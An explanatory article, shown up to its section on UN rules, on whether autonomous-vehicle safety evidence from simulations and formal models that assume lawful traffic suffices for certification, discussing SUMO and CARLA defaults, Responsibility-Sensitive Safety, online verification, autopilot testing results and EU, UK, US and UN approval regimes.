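# Certifying autonomous vehicles with tests that assume lawful traffic

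## Background: how autonomous vehicles are tested and approved

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself without expecting a human to watch the road. Before the public can buy or ride in one, its developer has to gather evidence that it drives safely, and much of that evidence comes from computer simulation. For example, a developer might test an AV at a simulated junction with traffic lights, where every other car stops at red. The AV might cross on green ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different weather, without a collision. These tests would not show how the AV responds at a similar junction on a public road if a driver on the cross street runs the red light.

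The ten thousand passes give almost no information about what happens next. An AV that never checks the cross street would have scored as perfectly as one that does, because no car in the simulation ever entered on red. Real drivers sometimes run red lights. According to a collision report on file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an SUV ran a red light on Bundy Drive in Los Angeles on the evening of 20 December 2024, struck a car crossing its path, swerved around a pedestrian and hit the front of a Waymo robotaxi. The Waymo was stopped at its own red light, so the crash does not show how it would have behaved while crossing on green.

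The lawful-traffic assumption is the premise that all other road users obey the traffic rules. A rule-following test environment is a simulation, test track or formal model built on that premise. A violation encounter is an event in which somebody breaks a rule and the AV must respond to stay safe. Anyone who assembles or judges safety evidence for an AV must decide whether to accept a pass in a rule-following test environment as support for certification, and whether to accept it in place of testing on real roads. Both questions matter most in mixed traffic, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road with pedestrians and cyclists.

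### The system, its conditions and the case for its safety

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The definitions here follow the text as first adopted. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, which includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. An ADS drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its developer designed it. An ODD might cover one district of a city, on streets with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow.

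A developer can narrow an ODD to exclude conditions the AV handles badly, such as snow, and the operator then keeps the AV off the road in those conditions. Rule-breaking by other people is much harder to exclude, since no public street is free of it and nobody can know before a trip whether a driver will run a red light along the route.

Testers break the ODD down into scenarios, which are described sequences of traffic situations. The Commission separates nominal scenarios, meaning foreseeable and non-critical interactions with other traffic, from critical ones, which involve unexpected conditions or shortcomings of the system and lead to an emergency response. Both kinds can involve lawful or unlawful traffic. For example, a scenario can be nominal even though another car is driving slightly above the speed limit, and low sun blinding a camera can produce a critical scenario in which everyone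 is obeying the rules.

The results then go into a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. For the AV at the junction, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in its district. A narrower supporting claim would be that it crosses junctions safely, with the ten thousand simulated crossings as evidence. Drawing that claim from the evidence assumes that other drivers stop at red, which is easy to leave unwritten. Several regulations set the standard for "acceptably safe" as the performance of a hypothetical competent and careful human driver, which the ADS has to match.

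### Simulation, test track and public road

Simulation is the cheapest of the three places where developers gather evidence. The driving software runs in a virtual world, sometimes connected to real hardware or even a whole car. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that simulation makes rare and hazardous situations repeatable and lets testers run many in parallel. One of the practitioners consulted in 2015 and 2016 for *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (Knauss, Schröder and colleagues, 2017) thought that the required millions of kilometres could be covered virtually in a couple of days.

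The weakness of simulation is that every part of it is a model, which may not match reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways in which a mismatch spoils a result. A simulator harsher or stranger than the real world raises false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that the vehicle does not have. A simulator more benign than the real world creates false confidence, because failures that would occur on the road never show up. Simulated traffic in which nobody breaks a rule has this second problem, because real road users sometimes do.

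A simulation therefore needs a credibility assessment, a check that it matches reality well enough for its results to count as evidence. The check has to cover the aspects of the simulation that matter to the test, because a simulator can reproduce camera images and tyre grip very accurately and still contain drivers who behave unlike real ones. In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of 235 studies reported measurements from more than one of four categories: sensors and perception, the behaviour of the ADS, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

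Track tests use a real vehicle on a real road surface, away from the public. Engineers use driving robots for precise, repeatable manoeuvres, and self-propelled soft dummies in place of other cars and pedestrians. They can have a dummy car run a red light in front of the AV repeatedly without anyone getting hurt. However, track tests are expensive and cover a limited range of scenarios. Knauss and colleagues found that carmakers tried to keep track testing to a minimum because of its cost, and that proving grounds at the time could not stage scenarios with several moving objects. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a review of test facilities, also ranks full-scale vehicles as the most realistic and most expensive option, because of the space, infrastructure and maintenance they need. Miniature vehicles cost less, but their motion only approximates that of a real car.

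The public road is the only one of the three places where other people behave as they please and break rules as often as they normally do. Testing there is slow and expensive, and any failure can injure a bystander, but it provides a measure of average risk. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, separate microscopic risk, the danger in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, such as the rate of fatal crashes that a system brings to society. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk. To calculate macroscopic risk from them, a developer must also know how often each scenario occurs, including those in which somebody breaks the law. Driving on public roads samples the real mix of scenarios directly, although a short campaign may include few encounters with violations, or none that are dangerous.

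### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before it can sell a vehicle type. In the EU, the manufacturer applies with a file that covers the operational design domain (ODD), the safety concept, the choice of nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and the results of its own validation. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the system against the regulation and issues a certificate for the type. The 2022 rules covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles operate on their roads. Before any sale, an assessor can ask which scenarios include road users who break the rules and why the others do not.

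In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. The standards developed around equipment and crash protection. In 2022 the agency revised those on occupant protection so that a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals could comply, but the revision did not address how well the vehicle drives. States add their own requirements; California, for example, issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles on its roads. At the federal level, though, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether its own evidence from tests that assume lawful traffic is good enough.

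In both systems, in-service monitoring, the collection of safety data from vehicles already on the road, can reveal what the earlier tests missed. The practitioners whom Knauss and colleagues consulted still considered it an open question whether simulation could count towards certification. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 now accept virtual tests that meet credibility criteria, alongside track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

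### Why developers want to replace road miles

Serious crashes are rare per kilometre, even with human drivers. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, an AV would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers; a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would need decades. Simulating ordinary traffic takes less time, but *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that testing an AV in a realistic simulation of everyday driving is still slow, because dangerous events are rare there too.

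Developers also can't speed up testing by staging dangerous situations on public streets. No authority would let a test driver run red lights in commuter traffic to see how an AV reacts. Developers have to wait for other drivers to do it, and a fault in the AV could then injure those drivers and their passengers.

Software updates make the problem worse, because developers revise an ADS continually and a revision can require fresh evidence. Suppose an AV has driven five million kilometres and its developer then replaces the module that predicts what other vehicles will do. Some of the evidence from those kilometres, such as that on braking hardware, probably still counts, but the record of how the AV responded to other drivers is most in doubt. By contrast, the developer can rerun a simulated test suite overnight.

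These are good reasons to want fewer road miles, whether or not the simulated traffic is lawful, but they do not prove that a substitute exists. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known methods for reducing field testing, using automatic emergency braking, a far simpler function than an ADS, as their example. They found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

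### How lawful behaviour enters a test environment

Formal proofs assume lawful behaviour by design. The engineer writes a mathematical model of the road, the AV and the other vehicles, and proves a statement of the form "if every other road user obeys the rules (R), the AV never collides (S)", or R ⇒ S. For the junction, R would include the condition that cars facing a red light stay behind their stop line. No car from the cross street can then occupy the space the AV is about to enter, which makes the rest of the proof easy. If a driver breaks R, the theorem remains true, because an implication with a false premise is always true, but it no longer guarantees S. A reviewer can at least see the assumption, because it is stated at the start of the theorem.

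In a traffic simulator the assumption usually sits in the default settings, where it is easier to miss. SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center, is a widely used example. Its standard model for following another car lets each vehicle go as fast as it can while always keeping enough distance to avoid a crash if the car in front brakes. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, part of the simulator's documentation, lists the settings that govern unlawful behaviour:

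| Behaviour of simulated road users | Setting | Default | Effect if the tester changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | `jmDriveAfterRedTime` | −1 | Cars stop at red |
| Ignoring vehicles with right of way | `jmIgnoreFoeProb` | 0 | Does not occur |
| Ignoring those already on the junction | `jmIgnoreJunctionFoeProb` | 0 | Does not occur |
| Overtaking on the right where the rules forbid it | `lcOvertakeRight` | 0 | Does not occur |
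| Driving above the speed limit | `speedFactor` | Centred on the limit, with a deviation of 0.1 | About 95% of cars aim for 80–120% of the limit |
| Forcing a way in after a long wait | `impatience` | 0, rising with waiting time | After 180 seconds, a driver takes any gap that avoids a collision |

So SUMO's default traffic is not entirely lawful. Speeds centre on the limit, so about half of the drivers try to exceed it, and a driver who has waited long enough will pull out even if someone with priority has to brake hard. But the default traffic leaves out the violations that most often give another driver no time to react, such as entering on red or failing to see a car that has priority. A safety case that relies on "SUMO traffic, default settings" therefore covers mild speeding and impatience but not red-light running.

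Violations are simple to switch on, but recording their consequences takes a further step. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, the simulator checks for collisions between vehicles crossing the same junction only when the user sets `--collision.check-junctions`. A tester could make cars run red lights, leave that option off and get a log with no junction collisions. The page describes the simulation of unsafe behaviour as "a developing subject".

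CARLA, an open-source simulator with detailed 3D graphics and sensor models, has similar defaults. In its source file *Parameters.cpp*, the default chance that a background car ignores a traffic light, a sign, another vehicle or a pedestrian is zero. Users can change these settings for each car. To illustrate this, CARLA's *Traffic manager* guide includes an example that gives every vehicle a random chance, up to 50%, of ignoring traffic lights, though this range is not an estimate of how people drive.

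Some newer simulators learn driving behaviour from recorded traffic and have no such switches. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) shows one of them, TrafficBotsV1.5, at a junction with a stop sign. A car from the side road turns without stopping or yielding, which looks like a realistic violation, but in the same run another car leaves the road and twenty seconds later is following no path at all. The rule-breaking may therefore be a model error, and a tester cannot assume that it occurs as often, or in the same form, as it does on real streets. Violations are also hard to count because most simulators for testing driving decisions contain no explicit traffic rules to check a car's behaviour against, according to *TrafficSignBench* (2026).

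Finally, tests can assume lawful traffic by omission, because a list of scenarios can look thorough without including a single encounter with a road user who breaks the law. The Commission's definition of critical scenarios covers heavy rain, glare and communication failures as well as traffic conditions, so a developer could fill that part of the list with bad weather and lost connections while every simulated driver stops at every red light. A reviewer can't find this gap from the headings alone and has to check what the other road users do in each scenario and whether it is legal.

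## Write down the safety claim and what it assumes about other drivers

Nobody can check the statement "the vehicle is safe" because it leaves out the conditions under which it should hold. A developer can make it checkable by adding those conditions: inside the ODD, if every other road user behaves within set A, the AV does not cause a collision. Set A contains every movement of other road users that the developer has allowed for. In the junction proof, R ⇒ S, A contains the movements the traffic rules allow, but a developer can also choose a wider or narrower A.

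For the AV at the junction, the claim might be: "If cross traffic stops at red and no car goes faster than 60 km/h, the AV does not cause a collision." An assessor can now ask what happens when a car arrives at 70 km/h or enters on red. The claim also assumes that the AV's sensors detect the other car and that its brakes work, and the developer needs separate evidence for both.

### Obeying the rules, causing crashes and being in crashes

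Developers make three claims about safety that are easy to mix up:

- The AV obeys the traffic rules.
- The AV does not cause crashes.
- The AV is rarely in crashes.

Suppose an AV crosses on green, within the speed limit, and hits a car that has run the red light. The AV has obeyed the rules, and most people would say that the other driver caused the crash, but the AV's passengers are no less hurt. An AV can also prevent a crash by breaking a rule, such as when it crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist.

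Each claim needs different evidence. To show that the AV obeys the rules, a developer can compare its actions with the traffic code. To show that it does not cause crashes, the developer needs a definition of causing one and a set A of behaviors assumed of other people. To show that it is rarely in crashes, the developer must also know how often other people act outside A and how often the AV crashes when they do, and a proof limited to A provides neither number.

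### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a provably safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model for proving that an AV does not cause crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The law requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others, and RSS turns one interpretation of this duty of care into formulas.

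The simplest formula gives the gap that an AV must keep behind another car on a single-lane road. In slightly shortened notation it is:

`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)`

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The values in the table are illustrative; the paper leaves it to regulators to set reasonable ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `d` | Smallest safe gap between the two cars | To be calculated |
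| `v_r` | Speed of the AV, which is behind | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| `v_f` | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| `ρ` | Response time of the AV | 0.5 s |
| `a` | Hardest acceleration of the AV during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| `b` | Weakest braking the AV will apply after that | 5 m/s² |
| `B` | Hardest braking assumed of the car in front | 6 m/s² |

The first two terms, 10 m and 0.25 m, are the distance the AV covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still accelerating. The third term, 44.1 m, is the distance it then needs to stop from 21 m/s. The last term, 33.3 m, is the distance the car in front covers while it brakes. The formula subtracts this distance because the AV can use that stretch of road too. The safe gap is therefore about 21 m.

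The proof is by induction over time. While the gap is at least `d`, the AV cannot hit the car in front. Once the gap drops below `d`, the AV must brake with at least `b` after the response time, as the model prescribes. Because the gap was just sufficient at that moment, the AV either restores a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap gets too small. The proof assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than `B` and does not reverse.

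Now suppose the driver in front sees a child in the road and brakes at 8 m/s², which is legal. That car stops in 25 m instead of 33.3 m, so the safe gap would have been 29.4 m. The AV, following at 21 m, is about 8 m too close. If it does no more than the model requires, it hits the stationary car at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h.

The AV may still avoid a crash. If it holds a steady speed during its response time and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops with almost 3 m to spare. But when the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, and only tests or further analysis can show how the AV would perform.

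Raising `B` would make the model safer but increase the gap. With no limit on `B`, the last term disappears and the AV has to keep 54 m, as if every car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this assumption would make normal traffic impossible.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later study of the formula, describes a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It also describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that measure whether cars in a simulation behave as the model assumes. A computer-checked proof rules out mistakes in the algebra, but it still depends on the chosen value of `B`.

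RSS also includes a theorem that no collisions occur if every car on the road responds as the model prescribes. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, introduces RSS with this theorem. The theorem is of little use in mixed traffic, because human drivers have not agreed to keep RSS distances. The result for a single following car is more useful, since it assumes only that the driver in front brakes no harder than `B` and does not reverse.

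### What RSS requires when somebody else breaks the rules

At traffic lights, RSS gives priority to the route with the green light. The AV may drive normally on green as long as cars on the other route can still stop before the junction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit this priority with the rule that "right of way is given, not taken". If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, an AV with a green light must brake for it if it has enough room.

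Their pedestrian example shows how much the safety claim depends on the word "responsible". A pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red signal, and a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it doesn't have to slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under the model. The claim that the AV does not cause crashes still holds, although somebody may have died. A court could also assign blame differently, since RSS is only one interpretation of the law.

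RSS adds a duty to try to avoid crashes caused by others. When another driver fails to respond properly, the AV must make an evasive manoeuvre if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. To find one, the AV assumes that the other car will keep doing what it is doing. There is no theorem that such a manoeuvre always exists.

For example, suppose an AV approaching a green light at 54 km/h detects a car on the cross street that isn't going to stop. The other car is also doing 54 km/h and is 20 m from the AV's path, so it will get there in 1.3 seconds. The AV needs 0.2 seconds to react, can brake at 8 m/s², and has to travel 8 m beyond the edge of the other car's path to clear it.

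- If the AV is more than 17 m from that path, it can stop in time.
- If it is less than 12 m away, it can get across first at its current speed.
- In between, it can do neither, and it will probably be hit or hit the other car unless it has room to swerve.

At 36 km/h, the dangerous stretch shrinks to between roughly 5 and 8 m. An AV that slows down a little at junctions with poor visibility would avoid some of these crashes. The priority rule alone doesn't require this when the light is green, though RSS has a separate rule about caution where the view is blocked. A developer who wants to claim that the AV is rarely in crashes has to examine these cases, even though the AV would not be responsible for them under RSS.

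### IEEE 2846: which assumptions a model must state

RSS needs a value for `B`, and other safety models need similar values. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumption an ADS safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. These assumptions include how fast others may travel, how hard they may accelerate and brake, how far they may turn or drift sideways, and how long they take to respond. The standard links them to common situations, such as following another car or passing a place where someone may be hidden.

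IEEE 2846 does not require RSS or any other model, and it leaves the numbers to the developer or regulator. Conformance therefore does not show that a vehicle will avoid collisions. Two developers could both follow the standard even if one assumes that cars on a 50 km/h street never exceed 50 km/h and the other allows for 70. The standard does let an assessor see the difference and ask for the data behind each figure. It provides no fallback for when real drivers exceed the assumed figure, so the developer has to show separately how the AV would cope.

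The standard is also based on foreseeable behaviour, which can be unlawful. A developer who sets other cars' top speed to the speed limit has chosen to assume lawful traffic and needs to justify that choice.

### Legal safety: checking each manoeuvre while driving

Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a method that checks safety repeatedly during each trip instead of proving it once in advance. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020) call the resulting property legal safety, which means that the AV never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

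Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe the cycle:

1. The software predicts every place that each nearby road user could occupy at each moment over a short period. This is called set-based prediction, because the result is a set of positions instead of one likely path.
2. It takes the first part of the route that the AV's planner wants to follow and adds a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking or moving onto the hard shoulder.
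3. It calculates the space that the AV itself could occupy along this combined path, including errors in steering and measurement.
4. If the AV's space never overlaps with anyone else's, the path is safe and the AV can start it. If there is an overlap and no other safe path is available, the AV carries out the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check.

The theorem is that an AV whose path does not overlap the predicted sets cannot collide with any road user who stays within them. The size of those sets depends on four assumptions: acceleration stays below a maximum, nobody reverses in a lane, nobody accelerates beyond a chosen top speed, and nobody changes into a lane for oncoming traffic. Only some of these are traffic rules. For example, a developer can set the top speed above the legal limit to cover ordinary speeding.

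The numerical assumptions need as much scrutiny as the rules. In their evaluation, Pek and colleagues allowed vehicles to accelerate at up to 8 m/s² and pedestrians at up to 0.6 m/s². A pedestrian who starts from rest at 0.6 m/s² moves 1.2 m in two seconds. At 2 m/s², the value in one of the RSS examples, they would move 4 m. Someone waiting 2 m from the AV's lane could run into the lane within two seconds while the prediction still showed it as free. Running isn't illegal in itself, so this gap in the movement model would exist even if everyone obeyed the law.

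The method does more than RSS to adapt its predictions once somebody breaks a rule. The software drops the violated assumption for that road user and keeps it for everyone else. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line, for instance, the software no longer assumes that it will stay out of the AV's lane. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the page for a tool that makes these predictions, explains that the offender's predicted area grows, which leaves less space for the AV.

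This works best when the violation is visible early, as with a car that is already speeding 200 m away. It is much weaker when the first visible violation is also the dangerous one. For example, until an oncoming car crosses the line, the software checks the AV's fail-safe trajectory against a prediction that the car will stay in its own lane. Once the car crosses, the software looks for a new safe trajectory. If it finds none, the AV has to fall back on the old one, which the software checked under an assumption that is now false. That trajectory may still work, because braking is often the right response, but the theorem no longer covers it.

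The approach has advantages for certification. The checking software sits between the planner and the controls, so Pek and colleagues argue that the planner needs no certification and that developers can update it freely. Prototypes of the checking modules had only a few thousand lines of code. If they are right, developers could skip much of the retesting after software updates, but only the retesting that covers crashes in which everyone else behaves as assumed.

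In the TUM press release *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff reported that simulations modelled on everyday traffic showed correct predictions, no accidents and no loss of driving performance. These simulations are a fair test of whether the method is practical, but their value as evidence about traffic violations depends on how many of the simulated drivers broke the rules.

Later work has kept the basic condition and applied it more widely. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extended the predictions to road users who may be hidden from the AV. *SanDRA* (2025) applies set-based prediction to an AV in which a large language model chooses the manoeuvres, and its safety check also relies on what other road users could legally do.

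### Tests of autopilots in law-abiding traffic

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist known for work on automatic verification, and his colleagues assume lawful traffic to simplify both design and testing. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) explain that the traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of free space, and that each vehicle is responsible only for driving safely within its own space. If all vehicles do so, the whole system is safe.

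This lets the engineer break a journey into a few basic situations. According to Li and colleagues, Bozga and Sifakis proved in separate work on autopilots that are "safe by design" that a vehicle which drives safely and legally in each successive situation does so along the entire route. Because a proof about a design does not show that an existing autopilot follows it, Li and colleagues also developed a test method.

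The method places the autopilot at the point where it must decide whether to wait or go. For example, the autopilot is at a yield sign while a car approaches on the main road at the speed limit. The tester uses the autopilot's acceleration to calculate how far away that car must be for the autopilot to cross safely, then runs tests with the car near that distance. If the autopilot crashes when it had a safe option, the autopilot is at fault.

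In the yield-sign tests of Apollo, an open-source autopilot, the vehicle had to clear a zone 24 m long, and the speed limit on the main road was 80 km/h. According to the published measurements, Apollo takes 5.0 seconds to cover 20 m from a standstill and 6.0 seconds to cover 30 m, so it needs about 5.4 seconds for 24 m. The critical distance is therefore 120 m, which is how far a car at 80 km/h travels in that time.

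At 100 km/h, the same car would travel 150 m. If it were 130 m away, an autopilot that measures the car's speed would wait, while one that assumes it is obeying the limit would pull out and still be in the junction when the car arrived. Both autopilots could pass every test with a car at 80 km/h.

The tests at traffic lights leave out even more. The autopilot has to enter the junction before its light turns red and leave before the cross street gets a green. The calculation doesn't include cars arriving on the cross street, because they are supposed to be waiting. The tests therefore don't cover drivers who run red lights, who are the main concern at the example junction.

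Li and colleagues ran the method on Apollo, Autoware, CARLA's built-in autopilot and LGSVL. They found accidents, software failures and traffic violations, and traced the accidents mainly to autopilots overestimating what the vehicle could do as it switched from waiting to going. In one series of merging tests, Apollo joined the main road safely when a car was not far ahead, but hit the approaching car when the road ahead was much emptier.

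*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight autopilots, including the original four. The percentages below are the shares of test cases in which the switch from waiting to going was unsafe. Where an autopilot failed every test from a given combination of starting position and speed, the table shows the number of such combinations.

| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
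|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lanes | 29.4% | Never advanced in 4 of 4 starts | 17.5%; never advanced in 2 of 4 starts | 10.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 61.2% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | Never advanced in 2 of 4 starts | Unsafe in 4 of 4 starts |

The testers chose the hardest cases that still had a safe solution, so these are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The failures are still serious, because they all happened in traffic that followed the rules and can't be excused by other drivers' violations. Tests with lawful traffic are therefore good at finding reasons to reject an autopilot.

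Passing is less informative, even for lawful traffic. Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots could pass a hard test and fail an easier one, although testers usually assume this won't happen. Seven of the eight also braked inconsistently. For example, Apollo can stop from 20 m/s in 50 m, slowing to 15 m/s with about 20 m left, but when it starts braking at 15 m/s it needs almost 32 m. Passing a test that starts at 20 m/s therefore does not prove that an autopilot could stop in the remaining distance if it started at 15 m/s.

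The 2025 paper also defends leaving violations out. Li and colleagues argue that if a driver runs a stop sign and hits the AV, the tester should not count this as a failure of the autopilot. They define a false rejection as a test failing an autopilot in a situation it could not have handled, and they show that this is a real problem. In one study with randomly placed simulated cars, the other cars were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. The test tool AV-Fuzzer produced 192 accidents, and others were at fault in 151 of them.

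However, a crash can be entirely the other driver's fault and still be easy to avoid, as when a car rolls through a stop sign 60 m ahead of an AV that has plenty of room to brake. The figures above show who was to blame, not how many of the crashes a good driver would have prevented. It is sensible to exclude unavoidable crashes from the tests, but excluding all violations also removes many situations that the AV should be able to handle.

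### Software that knows the Highway Code

Software that encodes the traffic rules can provide evidence about whether the AV itself obeys them. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) describe a program of this kind that they built, called RoTRA. They started with the 307 rules of the UK Highway Code, left out those that do not apply to autonomous cars, and split others into several parts, which gave them 313 rules.

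The AV sends RoTRA the context (standard driving or an emergency), its beliefs about its surroundings, and its intended actions. RoTRA finds every rule that matches and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. The AV then makes its own decision, which a certifier can compare with the list without seeing the manufacturer's source code.

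Collenette and colleagues ran a simple virtual driving test with a traffic light, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One simulated driver followed all the advice and completed the three tasks safely. Another, which the researchers called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it, although it was technically driving legally. An AV can therefore be dangerous even if it satisfies a narrow version of the claim that it obeys the rules.

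The experiment proves nothing about collisions. The researchers suggest that developers could formally prove that an AV never ignores a "must" instruction. That proof would depend more on assumptions about the AV than about other drivers. It would assume that RoTRA receives a correct and honest description of the road, and that the AV behaves the same way in tests and in traffic. The researchers cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars detected that they were being tested, as a reason not to take this for granted. If the AV wrongly registers the light as green, RoTRA will give it the wrong advice, although a record of what it registered would help investigators find the error.

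When another driver breaks the rules, RoTRA can still determine what the Code requires of the AV. In one example, these requirements include duties to show consideration for others and to drive with care and attention. These duties matter most when someone runs a red light, but Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to define and measure. A certifier can automatically confirm that the AV switched off its fog lights, but needs a different test to judge whether it took enough care around a car approaching too fast.

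### Why some assumption is unavoidable, and which one to choose

The case for limiting what an AV must handle is strong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, closely surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, nothing its driver does can guarantee an escape. The car can avoid that risk entirely only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this argument and observes that RSS and the work of Althoff and colleagues similarly offer no protection against behaviour for which the other party alone would be responsible.

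Trying to allow for everything other drivers might do would also stop the AV from driving. The gap it must leave behind another car rises from 21 m to 54 m if it assumes no limit on how hard that car can brake. In set-based prediction, the areas that other road users might occupy grow quickly and can eventually block the whole road. An AV this cautious would frustrate the drivers behind it, and some of them would probably overtake where they shouldn't.

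Stating the assumption could also reduce the road miles a developer needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating less than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. They argue that with RSS, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensors, because the formulas handle the planning. This is a serious argument for reducing road testing, but the promise covers only deaths for which the AV is responsible. The 100,000 hours don't show what happens to people when someone else is at fault.

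So A cannot include every possible behaviour. This does not mean it should include only lawful behaviour, because what is lawful differs from what people can reasonably expect on the road, as the examples in the table show. What counts as "reasonably foreseeable" in approval law is a separate question.

| Another road user's behaviour | Lawful? | Foreseeable? | Effect on the guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
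| Brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child | Yes | Yes | Breaks the RSS guarantee if `B` is 6 m/s² |
| Drives at 60 km/h where the limit is 50 | No | Yes | Set-based prediction can cover it, if its top speed is high enough |
| Enters a junction just after the light turns red | No | Yes | Outside the RSS guarantee and legal safety; RSS still requires an attempt to avoid the crash |
| Runs across the road against a red signal | No | Yes | As above |
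| Reverses at high speed along a motorway | No | Barely | Outside all of them |

The first row shows that the lawful-traffic assumption doesn't guarantee safety even when everyone obeys the law, because the numbers in the model can be too optimistic. The next three rows are violations that any experienced driver has seen and prepares for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that an AV should be careful enough to make up for "*reasonable* mistakes of other drivers". The founding paper of RSS therefore doesn't support treating every violation as solely the other driver's responsibility.

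The objection that a wider A makes the AV too cautious is stronger for some violations than for others. If the AV had to assume that any oncoming car might swerve into its lane, it could hardly use a two-way street. But it can watch the cross street for red-light runners while driving through on green with almost no effect on its driving, and slowing down slightly where a wall hides that street adds only a second or two. A developer should therefore justify each violation it excludes from A separately, with an estimate of how much covering that violation would slow or restrict the AV.

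A safety case can handle this by making several claims instead of one. For lawful behaviour within stated physical limits, the developer might claim, with a proof, that the AV never causes a collision. For foreseeable violations, such as speeding or late entry on red, the developer might claim that the AV avoids at least as many crashes as a competent and careful driver would. That claim needs tests with rule-breaking road users, because none of the guarantees above can establish it. For everything else, the developer might promise only that the AV will brake or steer to reduce the harm. An assessor who receives only the first claim and its proof should ask for evidence on the second.

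## Check what approval law demands when others break the rules

Several laws already hold AVs to a standard close to that of a competent and careful driver, or soon will. They differ in how strictly they require it and in who checks the evidence. The table shows to what extent a developer could meet each law's requirements in December 2026 with evidence from lawful traffic alone.

| Regime | Status | Would lawful-traffic evidence be enough? |
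|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Probably not, but the assessor has to make the case |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; has effect only through national law | As above |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full scheme planned for 2027 | Very unlikely |
| US federal law | Self-certification | Yes, until something goes wrong |
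| China | National rule based on the UN text | Unlikely |

### The UN rules: a safety case instead of a fixed test

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for driverless vehicles as two closely related texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

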